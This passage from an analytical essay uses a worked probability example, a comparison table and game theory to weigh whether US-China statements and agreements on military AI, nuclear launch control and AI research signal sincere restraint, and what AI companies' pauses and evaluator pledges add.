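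A rough calculation shows how little statements like those in Shenzhen should reassure Beijing on their own. Suppose Beijing starts out 50 percent confident that Washington is sincere, and that 90 percent of sincere governments and 80 percent of insincere ones would make such statements. Hearing them raises Beijing's confidence to 53 percent. Now suppose that, after three years of talks, 30 percent of sincere governments but only 3 percent of insincere ones would have offered something the other side could check. If Washington has made no such offer, Beijing's confidence falls to 45 percent, below where it began. That is just over the 44 percent that restraint requires at a 20 percent risk when defeat is worth −1, and far below the 71 percent it requires when defeat is worth −5. The percentages are invented, but the direction of the result is not sensitive to them.

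The reading that fits the governments best is that they agree only where speed matters least.

| Setting | What speed is worth | What the governments have agreed | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Little, if weapons can survive a first strike | Human control of the decision, in both sides' accounts | Nothing known that conflicts with the agreement |
| Starting a major military operation | Little | Human involvement, in the American account only | Neither has explained how it will work |
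| Fighting on the battlefield | A great deal in a few kinds of combat | Nothing specific | Both armies seek faster decisions |
| AI research | Disputed, possibly very large | To discuss risks and report incidents | Washington restricts chips in order to stay ahead |

The agreements become vaguer as speed becomes more valuable, roughly as the handicap view predicts. But removing human approval from AI research is also harder to detect than building a data centre, and that alone could prevent agreement, as it did when the superpowers negotiated over underground tests. The Lima accord counts against this second explanation, because the two sides agreed even though neither can easily check the other's nuclear procedures. Both causes are probably at work. The governments were willing to make a promise they could not easily check when breaking it would gain neither of them much.

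The companies only partly fit this reading. Their pauses and their pledge to admit evaluators concern AI research, where speed may matter most. They paused in large part because of harm to themselves, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has agreed to slow down in return for a rival doing the same. But they have given outsiders a way to examine AI research, which the two governments have left almost untouched.

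This record doesn't settle whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in AI research. In either game, a government would avoid making promises that could set it back to a rival it didn't trust, so the record would look much the same. The difference would appear only if one side made a verifiable offer to slow down, such as limiting its computing power in return for access to the other's laboratories. The other side would exploit that offer in a prisoner's dilemma but match it in an assurance game. The Trump administration has ruled out the kind of international rules that might contain such an offer, and China, which is behind, has reason to wait for the United States to go first.
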